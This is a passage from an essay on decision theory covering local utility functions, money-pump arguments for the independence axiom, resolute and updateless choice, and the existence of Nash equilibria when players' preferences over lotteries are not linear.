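| Local utility of A | 1.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Local utility of B | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.50 |

The agent's favourite option on a convex menu always maximises expected utility under the local utility function at that option. If another option had higher expected utility under this function, mixing in a little of it would raise V. This explains why the agent looks like an expected-utility maximiser on each menu, with A ahead on the first and B ahead on the second.

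Local utility functions are useful for more than small changes. If they all rise with money, for example, the agent always takes better odds of better prizes, because a series of small improvements leads from the worse lottery to the better one. But no single local utility function works everywhere. Bardsley (1993) notes in *Local utility functions* that the function changes when the risk changes by a large amount. The tangent at p = 0.3 values A for certain at 0.76, but its actual value to the agent is 0. The slope that guided the absent-minded driver had the same limitation.

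There may be no local utility function at the edges of the set of lotteries, where some outcome has probability 0. For example, the slope of √(p(1 − p)) grows without limit as p falls to 0, so no straight line through that end of the curve stays above it. *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine, 2023) gives another example, with three outcomes, and shows that two earlier papers wrongly ruled out such cases.

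### One large decision

In a comment on Nisan's post, Dai raises the problem of changing weights. Nisan replies that the agent faces only one menu, the set of all its policies for the future. If the agent assigns probabilities to the menus it might face, it can choose a single policy for all of them, and one set of weights will fit that policy.

This is a good reply, as the costly lotteries show. Suppose the agent is equally likely to get either menu. If it takes the lottery on both, its overall chances of A and B are 0.495 each. If it takes B for certain on the first menu and A for certain on the second, they are 0.5 each. So an agent that judges each menu separately has a lower chance of each outcome than it could have had by planning.

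However, the weights now depend on which menus the agent expects. If the first menu has probability 0.9, the agent's best policy is to choose the lottery from that menu and A for certain from the second, as if A were better than B on both menus. If the first menu has probability 0.1, the agent does best to choose as if B were better on both. The utility function that fits the policy therefore depends on what the agent expects to be offered as well as what it values.

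Dai adds that an agent may have to find the right policy by some other method before it can tell which weights fit, in which case it doesn't need the weighted sum to find the policy. A commenter under *Complete Class* makes a similar point about the Nash bargaining solution, in which two parties maximise the product of their gains from an agreement. The result is undominated, so it can be rationalised afterwards as maximising a weighted sum, but the parties did not reach it that way.

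If the values belong to people with different beliefs, avoiding waste even requires the weights to change over time. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves that when a machine acts for several people, an undominated policy must judge each person's utility by that person's own beliefs, and must shift weight towards the people whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. For example, if two people start with equal weights, and the first gives an observation a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.2, the first will have four times the weight of the second once the machine makes that observation.

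### Choosing a successor

A recent theorem would fix the weights across all menus without relying on what the agent expects to be offered. In *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026), a leader has to appoint a successor, who will then face one of several menus of lotteries, each arising with a given probability. The theorem's first condition is that an agent's choice depends only on the list of lotteries offered. The second is that if some candidate would get the same lottery as the leader from every menu, whoever the leader appoints must produce the same overall lottery as that candidate would. With finitely many outcomes, an agent meets both conditions exactly when it maximises expected utility and uses further utility functions to break ties.

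The agent that values lotteries at √(p(1 − p)) fails the second condition. Suppose there is an even chance that its successor can choose any p from 0 to 0.3, and that otherwise the successor must accept p = 0.8. One candidate would pick 0.3, as the leader would, making the overall chance of A 0.55. Another would pick 0.2, making it 0.5. The leader likes even odds best, so it appoints the second candidate rather than the one that chooses as it would.

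The leader has a reason for this. It cares about the overall odds, and a successor that looks only at its own menu would ignore the 0.8 that it might have had to accept. If the leader stayed in office, it could plan to pick 0.2 from the menu and then do so. That would violate the first condition instead, since its choice would depend on something that might have happened but didn't. The theorem shows that an agent with this value function cannot both judge every menu in isolation and want its successors to do the same. It doesn't show which of the two the agent should give up.

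The two conditions rule out more than non-linear value. An agent that meets them never chooses a mixture of two different lotteries when it could have had either one. So even an expected-utility maximiser violates them if it chooses between equally good options by tossing a coin instead of following a fixed rule.

### When mixing is costly or impossible

So far, the agent could always mix its options without penalty. In an example from a forum discussion, two friends are choosing where to have dinner, and one of them likes to plan ahead. For illustration, suppose the planner assigns a utility of 10 to restaurant X, 6 to Y and 7.5 to Z, but loses 6 if they go somewhere the planner hasn't prepared for. The other friend never needs to prepare, and assigns 6 to X, 10 to Y and 7.5 to Z.

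If they toss a fair coin between X and Y in the morning, the planner has time to prepare for whichever restaurant wins. The toss is then worth 8 to each of them, so it dominates Z. If they toss it a minute before dinner, the planner must prepare for one restaurant without knowing the result, and can expect only 5. The planner would then rather go to Y for certain, even though it is the planner's least favourite.

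If only late tosses are available, no lottery over the three restaurants dominates Z, so Z is a reasonable compromise. But Z does not maximise any weighted sum. With weight w on the planner, X is worth 6 + 4w and Y is worth 10 − 4w. These values add up to 16, so at least one of them is always 8 or more, which is higher than Z's 7.5.

The planner can still satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for outcomes that include the preparation. Corrao and colleagues restate a general model of this kind, in which an agent must act before a lottery is resolved. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, so its value for the lottery is the maximum of several linear functions. A mixture is therefore worth at most the average of its parts, and often less.

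Tossing the coin early enough solves the planner's problem, and Nisan's agent tosses its coin before doing anything else. But an early toss helps only if the agent learns the result in time and nobody responds to the odds the way the predictor in the guessing game does.

In other cases, a mixture of two possible strategies is not itself possible. Suppose programs can ask an oracle whether another program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may say yes with any fixed probability x. A program's behaviour can therefore depend on which oracle it has.

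Suppose the first program tosses a fair coin, and the second queries whether the first outputs 1 with probability above ½. If the answer is no, the second program makes move 3. If the answer is yes, it repeats the query, making move 1 if the answer is yes again and move 2 if it is no. If each query returns yes with probability x, moves 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x. The absent-minded driver's chances of reaching the motel, home and disaster follow the same formulas, because his two draws also share a single probability.

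With x = ½, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and with x = 1 the program always makes move 1. An even mixture of these two strategies would have probabilities of 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25. Move 1 has probability 0.625 only when x is about 0.79, but moves 2 and 3 then have probabilities of about 0.166 and 0.209. No oracle gives the even mixture, so the set of strategies is not convex and the separating line may not exist. A programmer could still get the mixture by writing a different program that flips its own coin, so the obstacle applies to a program whose code is already fixed.

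## Can an agent that prefers a mixture be exploited?

A money pump is a series of offers that gets an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Many philosophers and economists think preferences that expose an agent to a money pump are irrational, whatever the agent values. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, including independence.

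### Paying twice for nothing

In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because the gamble might leave them with nothing. They also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because both options might leave them with nothing. Let A be the certain million, B the even chance of $3 million and C getting nothing. A mixture that yields A with probability 2/3 and C otherwise gives a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Replacing A with B in that mixture gives a one-in-three chance of $3 million. The person therefore prefers A to B but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A, which violates independence.

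Suppose they start with the mixture of A and C.

1. Before the draw, a trader offers to replace A with B for $100. They accept, because they prefer the mixture of B and C.
2. With probability 1/3, the draw gives them C. They have nothing and are $100 poorer.
3. With probability 2/3, the draw gives them B. The trader offers to replace it with A for another $100, and they accept, because they prefer A to B.

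They end up with A less $200 or with C less $100. If they had refused both offers, they would have had A or C and paid nothing, so they are worse off however the draw goes. The size of the fees doesn't matter much, as long as a person will pay some small amount to get what they prefer.

Someone who sees the second offer coming can avoid this pump by refusing the first, since they know they would only swap back to A later. Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works on people with foresight. The person now starts with the mixture of B and C, and knows that if the draw gives them B, they can swap it for A. They would swap, so keeping the mixture leads to A or C. Before the draw, the trader offers to cancel the later swap for $100. They pay, because they prefer the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C, even with $100 taken off. But they could have had the mixture of B and C without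 paying, by refusing both the trader's offer and the swap.

A related pump exploits a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose a fair coin decides which pair such a person faces, and they start with the option they like less. Whichever pair comes up, they will pay to swap. Yet swapping in both cases doesn't change their overall chances before the toss, which are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. Someone who foresees this will pay a smaller fee in advance to avoid the offers, although refusing them would cost nothing.

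### Tossing again

An agent that prefers a fair toss between A and B to having either for certain seems vulnerable to a simpler money pump. The agent starts with A and pays a penny to toss for A or B. Once the coin lands, it has one of them for certain and again prefers a toss, so it pays another penny, and so on until it runs out of money.

Foresight can stop this money pump altogether. Suppose the agent knows that it will get exactly ten offers. It will buy the tenth toss whatever it holds by then, and that toss alone makes the odds even. The first nine tosses wouldn't change the final odds, so the agent refuses them and pays one penny for the tenth, which it wants.

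The agent is easier to exploit if it doesn't know which offer will be the last. Suppose that after each offer there is a 90% chance of another, and that the agent expects to buy every later toss. If it has A and refuses the current toss, there is a 10% chance that it never gets another, so its chance of ending up with A rises from 50% to 55%. If the fee is low enough, it will pay to keep that chance at 50%, and the same reasoning applies to every offer. On average it buys ten tosses, although buying the first and refusing the rest would have given it the same 50% chance of A.

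An endless series of offers is weaker evidence against the agent's preferences, because it can also leave people with ordinary preferences worse off. Gustafsson imagines someone who wants more money and gets an endless series of offers, each for more than the last. If they accept every offer, they must give everything back and pay a fee, so they end up with less than if they had accepted none, even though each acceptance looks like an improvement. He concludes that rationality cannot require them to accept every offer, and nobody would blame the loss on their preference for more money.

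The mother who would rather toss a coin than give her one treat directly to either child is indifferent between the children, so her preferences don't reverse in the way the first pump needs. Gustafsson shows how to get a reversal by making one outcome slightly worse. Suppose giving the treat to Robbie costs her a penny. She would now rather give it directly to Bobbie than directly to Robbie, but she still prefers the toss to either. If Robbie wins, however, she can save the penny by giving the treat to Bobbie after all. If she would do that, Bobbie gets the treat whichever way the coin lands. So she would pay another penny in advance to make the result binding, although she could abide by it for free.

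This pump works only if the mother would overturn a fair toss to save a penny. A mother who tosses the coin to be fair would presumably neither do that nor toss again each time the coin picked a winner.

### Judging only what is left

All these pumps assume that after a draw, the agent ranks its remaining options as if the draw had never happened. Decision theorists call this consequentialism, but it is unrelated to the moral theory of that name. The economist Peter Hammond used it to derive independence in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He represents a decision as a tree that branches when the agent chooses, when a chance event with known probabilities occurs, or when the agent learns something about an uncertain state of the world.

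*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, sets out the argument with a second premise, dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to carry out the plan it preferred at the start. Suppose an agent prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C, and doesn't have to choose between A and B until the draw has ruled out C. At the start, it prefers the plan of choosing B, so by dynamic consistency it chooses B once C is ruled out. By consequentialism, it would also choose B over A if there had been no draw. So, unlike the person in the first pump, it can't prefer A to B.

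The derivation also relies on reduction, because it treats the plan of choosing B as a one-stage lottery. Hammond returns to the argument in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), where he considers all finite decision trees, including the smaller trees that remain after some branches have been passed. He regards this as an advance on the 1988 paper.

Gustafsson calls the corresponding assumption decision-tree separability. It is attractive because an agent can no longer affect the branches it has left behind. If something about those branches still matters to the agent, Gustafsson holds that it should be part of the description of the outcomes. The agent's preferences between the remaining outcomes then already reflect everything it cares about.

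An agent could keep consequentialism, violate independence and plan around its own later choices. The 2026 essay calls this sophisticated choice and originally claimed that it protects against money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that it doesn't, if a money pump means paying for something one could have kept for free, as the person who pays $100 to cancel a later swap does. The essay's author then added a correction. An agent that wants to violate independence safely therefore has a better chance if it gives up consequentialism.

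### Risks already borne

Machina proposed this in the 1989 paper that discusses the mother and her treat. If an agent values lotteries as wholes, a risk it has run can still affect how it ranks the remaining options, even though the bad result didn't happen. After the draw has ruled out C, the agent should keep comparing V(pA + (1 − p)C) with V(pB + (1 − p)C), rather than V(A) with V(B).

If the person whose draw has given them an even chance of $3 million ranks their options in this way, they still see a choice between a one-in-three chance of $3 million and a two-in-three chance of $1 million, so they keep the gamble. In the first pump, the trader gets only the first $100, which the person paid for a mixture they preferred. In the version with foresight, the trader gets nothing, because the person can count on themselves to refuse the swap.

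The mother also stops tossing. Suppose she uses the geometric average, which values a single fair toss at 0.5. Robbie wins, and she considers tossing again. If she would have accepted a win for Bobbie, tossing again reduces Robbie's overall chance to 1/4, which is worth only about 0.43. If she would have tossed again whoever won, his overall chance is still 1/2, and she has paid for a toss that doesn't change it.

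A drawback of Machina's approach is that an agent's choices depend on its history. Two people with the same tastes might each have an even chance of $3 million, one from a lucky draw and the other as a gift. If both are offered $1 million instead, the first refuses and the second accepts, although they face the same possible futures. It is also unclear how far back the agent should look, since it has been running risks for as long as it has existed. If it learns of an earlier draw, its preference between A and B may reverse even though A and B haven't changed.

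Gustafsson doesn't accept that the mother's case supports Machina. He agrees that she may prefer to give the treat to the winner of the toss, but explains this by counting a treat won fairly as a different outcome from one given unfairly. She can then choose among the remaining outcomes without considering what might have happened.

This saves consequentialism, but it also blocks the money pumps, because the mother no longer prefers to overturn the result or toss again. Once the outcomes include the odds, as her preference for a fair coin requires, independence applies to almost nothing. Gustafsson acknowledges a similar problem for money-pump arguments in general. If outcomes record what else the agent could have chosen, the decision trees that the arguments need may be impossible. He responds by restricting what an agent may rationally care about. For example, he thinks it is irrational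 to value avoiding a money pump for its own sake. He does not say this about fairness, so his argument gives the mother no reason to stop tossing coins. It does apply to an agent that wants a toss beforehand but attaches no importance to it afterwards.

### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed another way to give up consequentialism in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent picks the best plan for the whole decision tree and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. The person who planned to keep the gamble on $3 million therefore refuses the certain million after the draw.

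Gustafsson argues that following the plan after the draw seems plausible only until someone explains how it works. If the agent still prefers A after the draw, keeping B means acting against its own preference. Defenders reply that following the plan is better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that the alternative to keeping B is now A, which the agent prefers.

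Alternatively, adopting the plan might change the agent's preferences so that it now wants B. It then avoids exploitation, but only by abandoning the preferences it set out to defend. Or the agent might become unable to depart from the plan. But the original problem did not let the agent bind itself, and if we add that option, we can attach a large enough penalty that the agent would reject it.

The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans. Gustafsson objects that its reasons for adopting a plan may no longer apply, and that having adopted it is not a further reason to continue. Similarly, he argues that if an agent wants to avoid being money-pumped, a chance it has already lost to keep something for free is a sunk cost. Calling the wish to keep to its plans a "second-order" preference doesn't help, because the agent's overall preferences should already include it. A milder rule,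 on which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to, has no effect here because the agent prefers A.

These objections are strong if the agent would rather have A once the draw is over. But an agent may care about the whole lottery throughout. When Thornley raises Gustafsson's objections, *On The Independence Axiom* replies that the agent has one preference about the entire course of events, so it neither acts against that preference nor changes it. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* makes the related argument that if an agent's attitudes to prospects give those prospects value in their own right, the outcomes it ends up with aren't enough to show that its choices over time are irrational.

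An agent of this kind doesn't need willpower, because it ranks A above B when there has been no draw and B above A after this particular draw, much as Machina recommends. So its choices also depend on its history. One commenter under the essay points out that resolute choice relies on a special time when the agent fixes its strategy. There is such a time in a game that begins with a first move, but usually not in the rest of life.

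### Paying after a lost toss

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before it observes anything, and follows that policy whatever it then observes. It doesn't need to plan in advance, because it can work out later which policy it would have chosen. This is how the married couple in Garrabrant's example behave, having chosen Atlanta over Boston as their fallback from California. If the job in California falls through and someone offers them Boston for a penny, they refuse, because they still take account of the good chance that Bob had.

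If an agent makes only one choice, between policies, a trader can't exploit differences between its earlier and later preferences. Choosing this way also removes a reason to accept independence. In a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, Garrabrant says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that after an observation, an agent stops caring about the possible worlds where it observed something else. He concludes that expected utility maximisation is a mistake.

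Updateless agents need not violate independence, although counterfactual mugging is the usual example given to show that they do. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the agent loses the toss, the predictor asks it for $100. If the agent wins, the predictor gives it $10,000, but only if it would have paid after losing. Once the agent has lost, paying will not get it the prize, but an updateless agent pays anyway because it judges policies by their value before the toss. Suppose that its utility is the number of dollars it gains.

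| Policy | If it wins the toss | If it loses the toss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after losing | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse after losing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let P be losing $100, N be losing nothing and M be winning $10,000. The agent prefers N to P. But it pays the $100, so it also seems to prefer an even mixture of P and M to an even mixture of N and M, which would violate independence.

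An agent that would refuse gets no prize when it wins the toss, so its policy gives it N for certain, not a mixture of N and M. The two policies therefore have no common part, and independence doesn't determine how to rank them. If somebody offered the agent the two mixtures directly, it would choose the one with N, which is worth $5,000 rather than $4,950. The agent's value function is linear, and its policy changes the outcome map because the predictor responds to that policy.

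A commenter under the essay suggests another case, in which the predictor asks for $1 whichever way the coin lands. Before asking, it predicts what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and it penalises the agent, say by $1,000, if it would have refused. An agent that always pays loses $1. An agent that considers only what it can still affect always refuses, because the prediction has already been made, and loses $1,000. It does worse than the paying agent however the coin lands, and proponents of money-pump arguments make the same complaint about agents that violate independence. The loss here comes from consequentialism, and the agent's preferences over lotteries can again be linear, although the commenter presents the case as a challenge to independence.

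An updateless agent may therefore have a linear or a non-linear value function. Keeping to a policy protects the agent from the pumps if its value function is non-linear, and an agent with a linear one may still pay the predictor. In either case, the agent sometimes gives something up for the sake of possibilities that it knows did not happen, as when it pays $100 after losing the toss and gets nothing back. Like the resolute agent, it also needs a starting point from which to value its policies, and a different starting point can change what it does. For example, if its first probabilities already took account of the lost toss, it would have no reason to pay.

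### An agent that maximises growth

*On The Independence Axiom* compares independence with Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians eventually found they could drop without contradiction. The essay is right that Hammond's premises imply independence, but that an agent can avoid money pumps without satisfying those premises if it keeps to its best plan. Its main example of such an agent is less convincing.

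The example comes from ergodicity economics, an approach developed by Ole Peters and his collaborators, which evaluates a gamble by how fast wealth grows over time. Suppose each bet has an equal chance of raising an agent's wealth by 50% or reducing it by 40%. The agent's expected wealth grows by 5% per bet. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so an agent that keeps betting will almost certainly lose nearly everything. An agent that maximises long-run growth therefore refuses. If each bet instead wins $50 or loses $40, regardless of the agent's wealth, the agent gains an average of $5 per bet in the long run and so accepts.

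In effect, the agent uses the logarithm of wealth as its utility when gains multiply, and wealth itself when they add. The essay treats this as a violation of independence, because the agent's utility function depends on its surroundings. A commenter objects that the agent has fixed preferences over final lotteries, and that the surroundings change the lottery each bet leads to. An expected-utility maximiser that always uses the logarithm of final wealth would also refuse the first kind of bet. If it had $1,000, it would accept a single 50/50 bet to win $50 or lose $40, because 1,050 × 960 is more than 1,000 × 1,000.

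The essay's author replies that the two agents still differ. With only $100, the logarithmic agent would refuse a bet to win $50 or lose $40, whereas ergodicity economics values additive bets at their average payoff, however large they are. The author adds that the growth-maximising agent cares about the process that produces its wealth as well as the final amounts. The commenter answers that risking a large part of one's wealth invites ruin, so it is a strange way to pursue growth.

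The objection seems right. If the agent cares only about final wealth, a new betting process changes the outcome map but not the agent's preferences. If the agent also cares about the process, it may rank two processes differately even though they lead to the same lottery over final wealth. It is then not ranking lotteries over wealth alone, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern set-up doesn't apply unless the process is counted as part of the outcome. The same problem affects the author's own example of a violation, in which the agent's preference between two bets flips when they are combined with a different process.

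Another commenter notes that the essay shows only that the growth-maximising agent keeps to its plan, which an expected-utility maximiser also does. To show that the agent gives up consequentialism, the essay would need a case where reconsidering later would lead the agent away from its plan. The same commenter finds a mistake in the essay's defence of Allais's pattern. The essay argues that people can take more risk when they have a large safety net, but in Allais's pattern they take less. The two pairs of options differ in what they give in a shared 89% of cases, and people choose the safe option when they would get $1 million in those cases and the risky one when they would get nothing.

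In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai says that updateless decision theory came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Dai's 2009 post about indexical uncertainty, suggested that the problem with independence extends to other kinds of uncertainty, and Dai wrote up updateless decision theory two months later. But another commenter on the essay doubts that the theory violates independence, since an updateless agent can still have a numerical utility function when it chooses between policies. Dai's original version did maximise expected utility over mathematical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from logic alone but that the agent has not worked out. He described this as a placeholder, and as far as he knows, nobody has found what should replace it.

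## What happens to games when players' preferences are not linear?

In most of the examples so far, one agent chose and the rest of the world followed a fixed rule, but in a game the other players choose too. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. Many games have a Nash equilibrium only if players can randomise, so the theory depends on how players value their own randomised strategies.

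### Mixing without a reason to mix

In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each put down a coin. Row wins both coins if they match, and Column wins both if they don't. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always want to switch. But if each player tosses a fair coin, the other wins half the time whatever they do, so neither can gain by changing.

Suppose Column plays heads with probability q and Row plays heads with probability p. If Row maximises expected utility, her expected utility is a straight line in p, as in the guessing game with a fixed q, so she mixes only when the line is flat and every p is equally good. In equilibrium, her choice of p matters only because it keeps Column indifferent. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, concludes that a player who knows the others are playing their part of a mixed equilibrium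 has no positive reason to play her own.

Tossing a fair coin guarantees that Row breaks even on average, whatever Column does, but Zollman points out that the guarantee has no value in itself under expected utility theory. If Row expects Column to know her odds, however, she is in the same position as the agent in the guessing game and has an ordinary reason to toss the coin.

The same indifference makes equilibrium possible. Row's best reply is tails when q is below ½ and heads when q is above ½. At exactly ½, every p is a best reply, so a graph of her best replies is an unbroken line with a step in it. Column's best replies form a similar line, and the two must cross. John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium generalises this. It requires each player's best replies to form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply.

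Linearity guarantees the convexity that Nash's proof needs, but Crawford (1990) notes in *Equilibrium without Independence* that a weaker condition, quasiconcavity, is enough. Quasiconcave preferences never rank a mixture below both of its parts. The proof therefore still works for the mother who prefers a fair toss to giving her treat directly to either child, but it can fail for players who dislike mixtures.

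### A game without an equilibrium

Suppose Row wins prize x if both players choose heads, prize y if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. Column is an expected-utility maximiser who wants a mismatch. Row values a lottery at P(x)² + P(y)², so her value is

V = p²q² + (1 − p)²(1 − q)².

If Column plays heads half the time, either definite choice gives Row a half chance of one prize, which is worth ¼ to her. An even mix gives her a quarter chance of each prize, which is worth only ⅛. For any q, V is a U-shaped function of p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, and Row never mixes. But if Row always plays heads, Column plays tails, and Row would then rather play tails. The same happens with heads and tails swapped, so there is no Nash equilibrium. In the graph of best replies, Row's line now has a gap where the step was, and Column's line passes through that gap.

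One could dismiss this example because Row's preferences are strange. She values either prize at 1 if she is certain to get it, but values an even chance of x or y at ½, although she would be sure to win a prize as good as x. This violates stochastic dominance, the rule that an agent should never rank one lottery below another that gives no better chance of reaching any level of outcome. The example also depends on Row treating x and y as different. If both were the same sum of money and she cared only about her chance of winning it, then at q = ½ nothing she did would change that chance, and it would be an equilibrium for both players to toss fair coins. Crawford makes this point about a similar game with equal prizes.

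But the problem remains when the prizes are unequal and Row respects stochastic dominance. For illustration, let A be her chance of a larger prize, which she wins if both play heads, and B her chance of a smaller one, which she wins if both play tails. Suppose she values a lottery at

V = 3A + B + A² + B².

The larger prize is worth 4 for certain and the smaller one 2, and moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one always raises V. If Column plays heads with probability ⅓, heads and tails are each worth about 1.11 to Row, but an even mix of them is worth only 0.97. She again refuses to mix, so there is no equilibrium. Crawford proves that games of this form in which Column pays Row unequal sums have no equilibrium if both players respect stochastic dominance and one of them strictly dislikes mixtures.

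Some people seem to dislike mixtures. Crawford describes an experiment by Coombs and Huang in which subjects ranked two lotteries and a mixture of them. 45% of the rankings were inconsistent with linearity. Of these, 59% were consistent with liking mixtures and 41% with disliking them.

### Moving the mixture into beliefs

Row may be able to keep Column guessing without tossing a coin. Zollman describes a simplified poker game in which two players each put in $1 and get a card with a number between 0 and 1. Everyone can see the second player's card, but only the first player can see her own. She can bet $2 or nothing, and the second player can match the bet or give up. If the visible card is ½, the first player should bet on all her winning cards and bluff on half of her losing ones. She can toss a coin each time she has a losing card, or she can bluff whenever her card is below ¼. The second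 player can't see her card, so he is just as uncertain either way.

John Harsanyi showed that small private differences in what players want can do the same. In Zollman's version of matching pennies, each player gets a small bonus or penalty for playing heads, which the other can't see. If these are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.2, each player plays heads when their own bonus is above about 0.05. Row then plays heads about 51% of the time and Column about 49%, although each always strictly prefers the side they play. As the bonuses shrink, both frequencies approach ½.

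Many game theorists now hold that each player chooses a definite action, and that every mixed strategy describes what the others believe about that choice. Zollman quotes this view from Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995). The reinterpretation doesn't change which mixtures count as equilibria if players maximise expected utility, but it does if they dislike mixtures.

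Crawford uses this to repair the theory with an "equilibrium in beliefs", a pair of beliefs, one about each player, that give positive probability only to best replies. In the game with unequal prizes, Row believes that Column plays heads with probability ⅓, and Column believes that Row plays heads with probability ½. Both actions are then best replies for each player. Row can pick one and play it for certain, so she doesn't face Column's uncertainty about her action.

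Crawford proves that every finite two-player game has an equilibrium in beliefs if preferences are continuous. The proof replaces each player's preferences with quasiconcave ones by filling in the missing mixtures, finds a Nash equilibrium of the new game, and translates it back to the original game. If nobody dislikes mixtures, the equilibria in beliefs are the Nash equilibria. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends Aumann and Brandenburger's results, on what players must know and believe for an equilibrium to arise, to a large class of players who don't maximise expected utility.

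The repair assumes that Column can't work out which action Row has picked. If he could, he would always choose the other side. Row may then have a strategic reason to randomise, even though she dislikes mixtures as much as before. Suppose that in the game with prizes x and y, Column can read p but can't see the coin. Row gets 0 if she plays either side for certain. If she sets p at 0.51, Column always plays tails, and Row has a 0.49 chance of y, which is worth about 0.24.

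### Whose probabilities?

If Row maximises expected utility, her value is linear in p for any fixed q, and linear in q for any fixed p. Either property can hold without the other.

Suppose Row squares her chance of winning for each of her own actions, and then takes an ordinary average over her own coin. Her value is

pq² + (1 − p)(1 − q)²,

which is linear in her own probability but not in Column's. At q = ½ it is ¼ for every p, so two fair coins form a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose she squares the chance that her coin gives her for each of Column's actions, and averages over those actions. Her value is

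qp² + (1 − q)(1 − p)²,

which is linear in Column's probability but not in her own. At q = ½, either definite choice is worth ½ to her and an even mix is worth ¼. She never mixes, so there is no Nash equilibrium.

Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, show how such differences can arise. They drop reduction, so how a gamble is divided into stages can matter, but they keep a version of independence for compound lotteries. A player values a compound lottery by first replacing each second-stage lottery with the certain sum of money that is just as good. The players move simultaneously, but each may think of the game as if one of them moved first.

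If Row thinks she moves first, she uses her coin to choose between lotteries whose outcomes depend on Column's action. If two actions are equally good, they have the same certain equivalent, so a coin toss between them has that certain equivalent too. Her best replies therefore form a convex set. If both players think this way, a Nash equilibrium always exists, even if neither maximises expected utility.

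If Row thinks of herself as moving second, she evaluates her own randomisation separately for each action Column might take. Dekel and colleagues prove that her set of best replies is then convex in every game, against every strategy of Column's, only if she maximises expected utility. In their example, Row judges a lottery by the average of its worst half. When Column plays right with probability ⅔, Row does best either by never playing down or by playing it at least three-quarters of the time. Column will mix only if Row plays down exactly half the time, so the game has no equilibrium. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether only expected-utility maximisers are sure to have an equilibrium in every game of this kind.

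To a player, an opponent's mixed strategy is much like uncertainty about the weather, but she chooses her own. Evidence about how people value risks they are given therefore doesn't settle how they value randomising their own choices, unless we also assume reduction, which means that people care only about the final probabilities of outcomes and not about the stages that produce them.

### After the coin has landed

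When players like mixtures, their game has a Nash equilibrium, but they may not carry out their part of it. After seeing the result of randomising, a player may want to randomise again, just as an agent who prefers a coin toss may want to toss again. Zollman argues that such a player would rather not learn the result, and that any theory on which someone strictly prefers a mixture has to deal with this conflict over time.

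Dekel and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with this problem. In the first, Row has the same preferences over lotteries before and after the toss. She will then carry out her best mixture if she never ranks a mixture above both its parts, because every action in that mixture must itself be a best reply. But Nash's proof also requires that she never rank a mixture below both its parts. Together, these requirements amount to betweenness. She could instead consider only mixtures she would carry out, but her best reply may then jump when Column's odds change slightly, which again undermines the existence proof.

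In the second, which follows Machina, Row still takes account of the risks she has already borne. She always carries out her plan, but we can no longer solve a game by starting from the end and judging each remaining part on its own. Dekel and colleagues give an example that is essentially a game of perfect information, in which three equilibria survive a standard test that normally removes implausible ones.

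The third starts from Row's preferences after the toss and uses them to calculate what the toss is worth beforehand. If she thinks of herself as moving first, she has no reason to change her mind and equilibria exist, but she has to give up reduction. More recently, *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility* assumes that a player ranks its own strategies separately for each belief about its opponents. In that framework, a player doesn't have to maximise expected utility to carry out its plans and judge each situation by what is still possible.

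### Handing the coin to someone else

A player could also let a machine or a trusted person toss the coin and act on the result without consulting her again. Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, call this a black-box strategy. Cumulative prospect theory describes people who give probabilities more or less weight than expected utility theory does, often giving small ones too much. Phade and Anantharam prove that, within this theory, only expected-utility maximisers satisfy betweenness.

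In one of their examples, Alice can have a 34% chance of $20,000 or a 17% chance of $30,000. In their model, these are worth about 969 and 932 to her. A mixture that selects the first lottery with probability 16/17 gives her a 32% chance of $20,000 and a 1% chance of $30,000. She gives the 1% chance so much weight that the mixture is worth about 1,023. But if she made the random choice herself and it selected the second lottery, she would switch to the first, so she needs the black box.

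The other players may know which black box a player uses, or they may be uncertain about that too. Phade and Anantharam therefore distinguish four kinds of equilibrium.

| Equilibrium | What each player chooses | What the others know about it | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | A definite action | The action | No |
| Mixed action | A definite action | Only how likely each action is | Yes |
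| Black-box | A mixture that a device carries out | The mixture | No |
| Mixed black-box | A mixture that a device carries out | Only how likely each mixture is | Yes |

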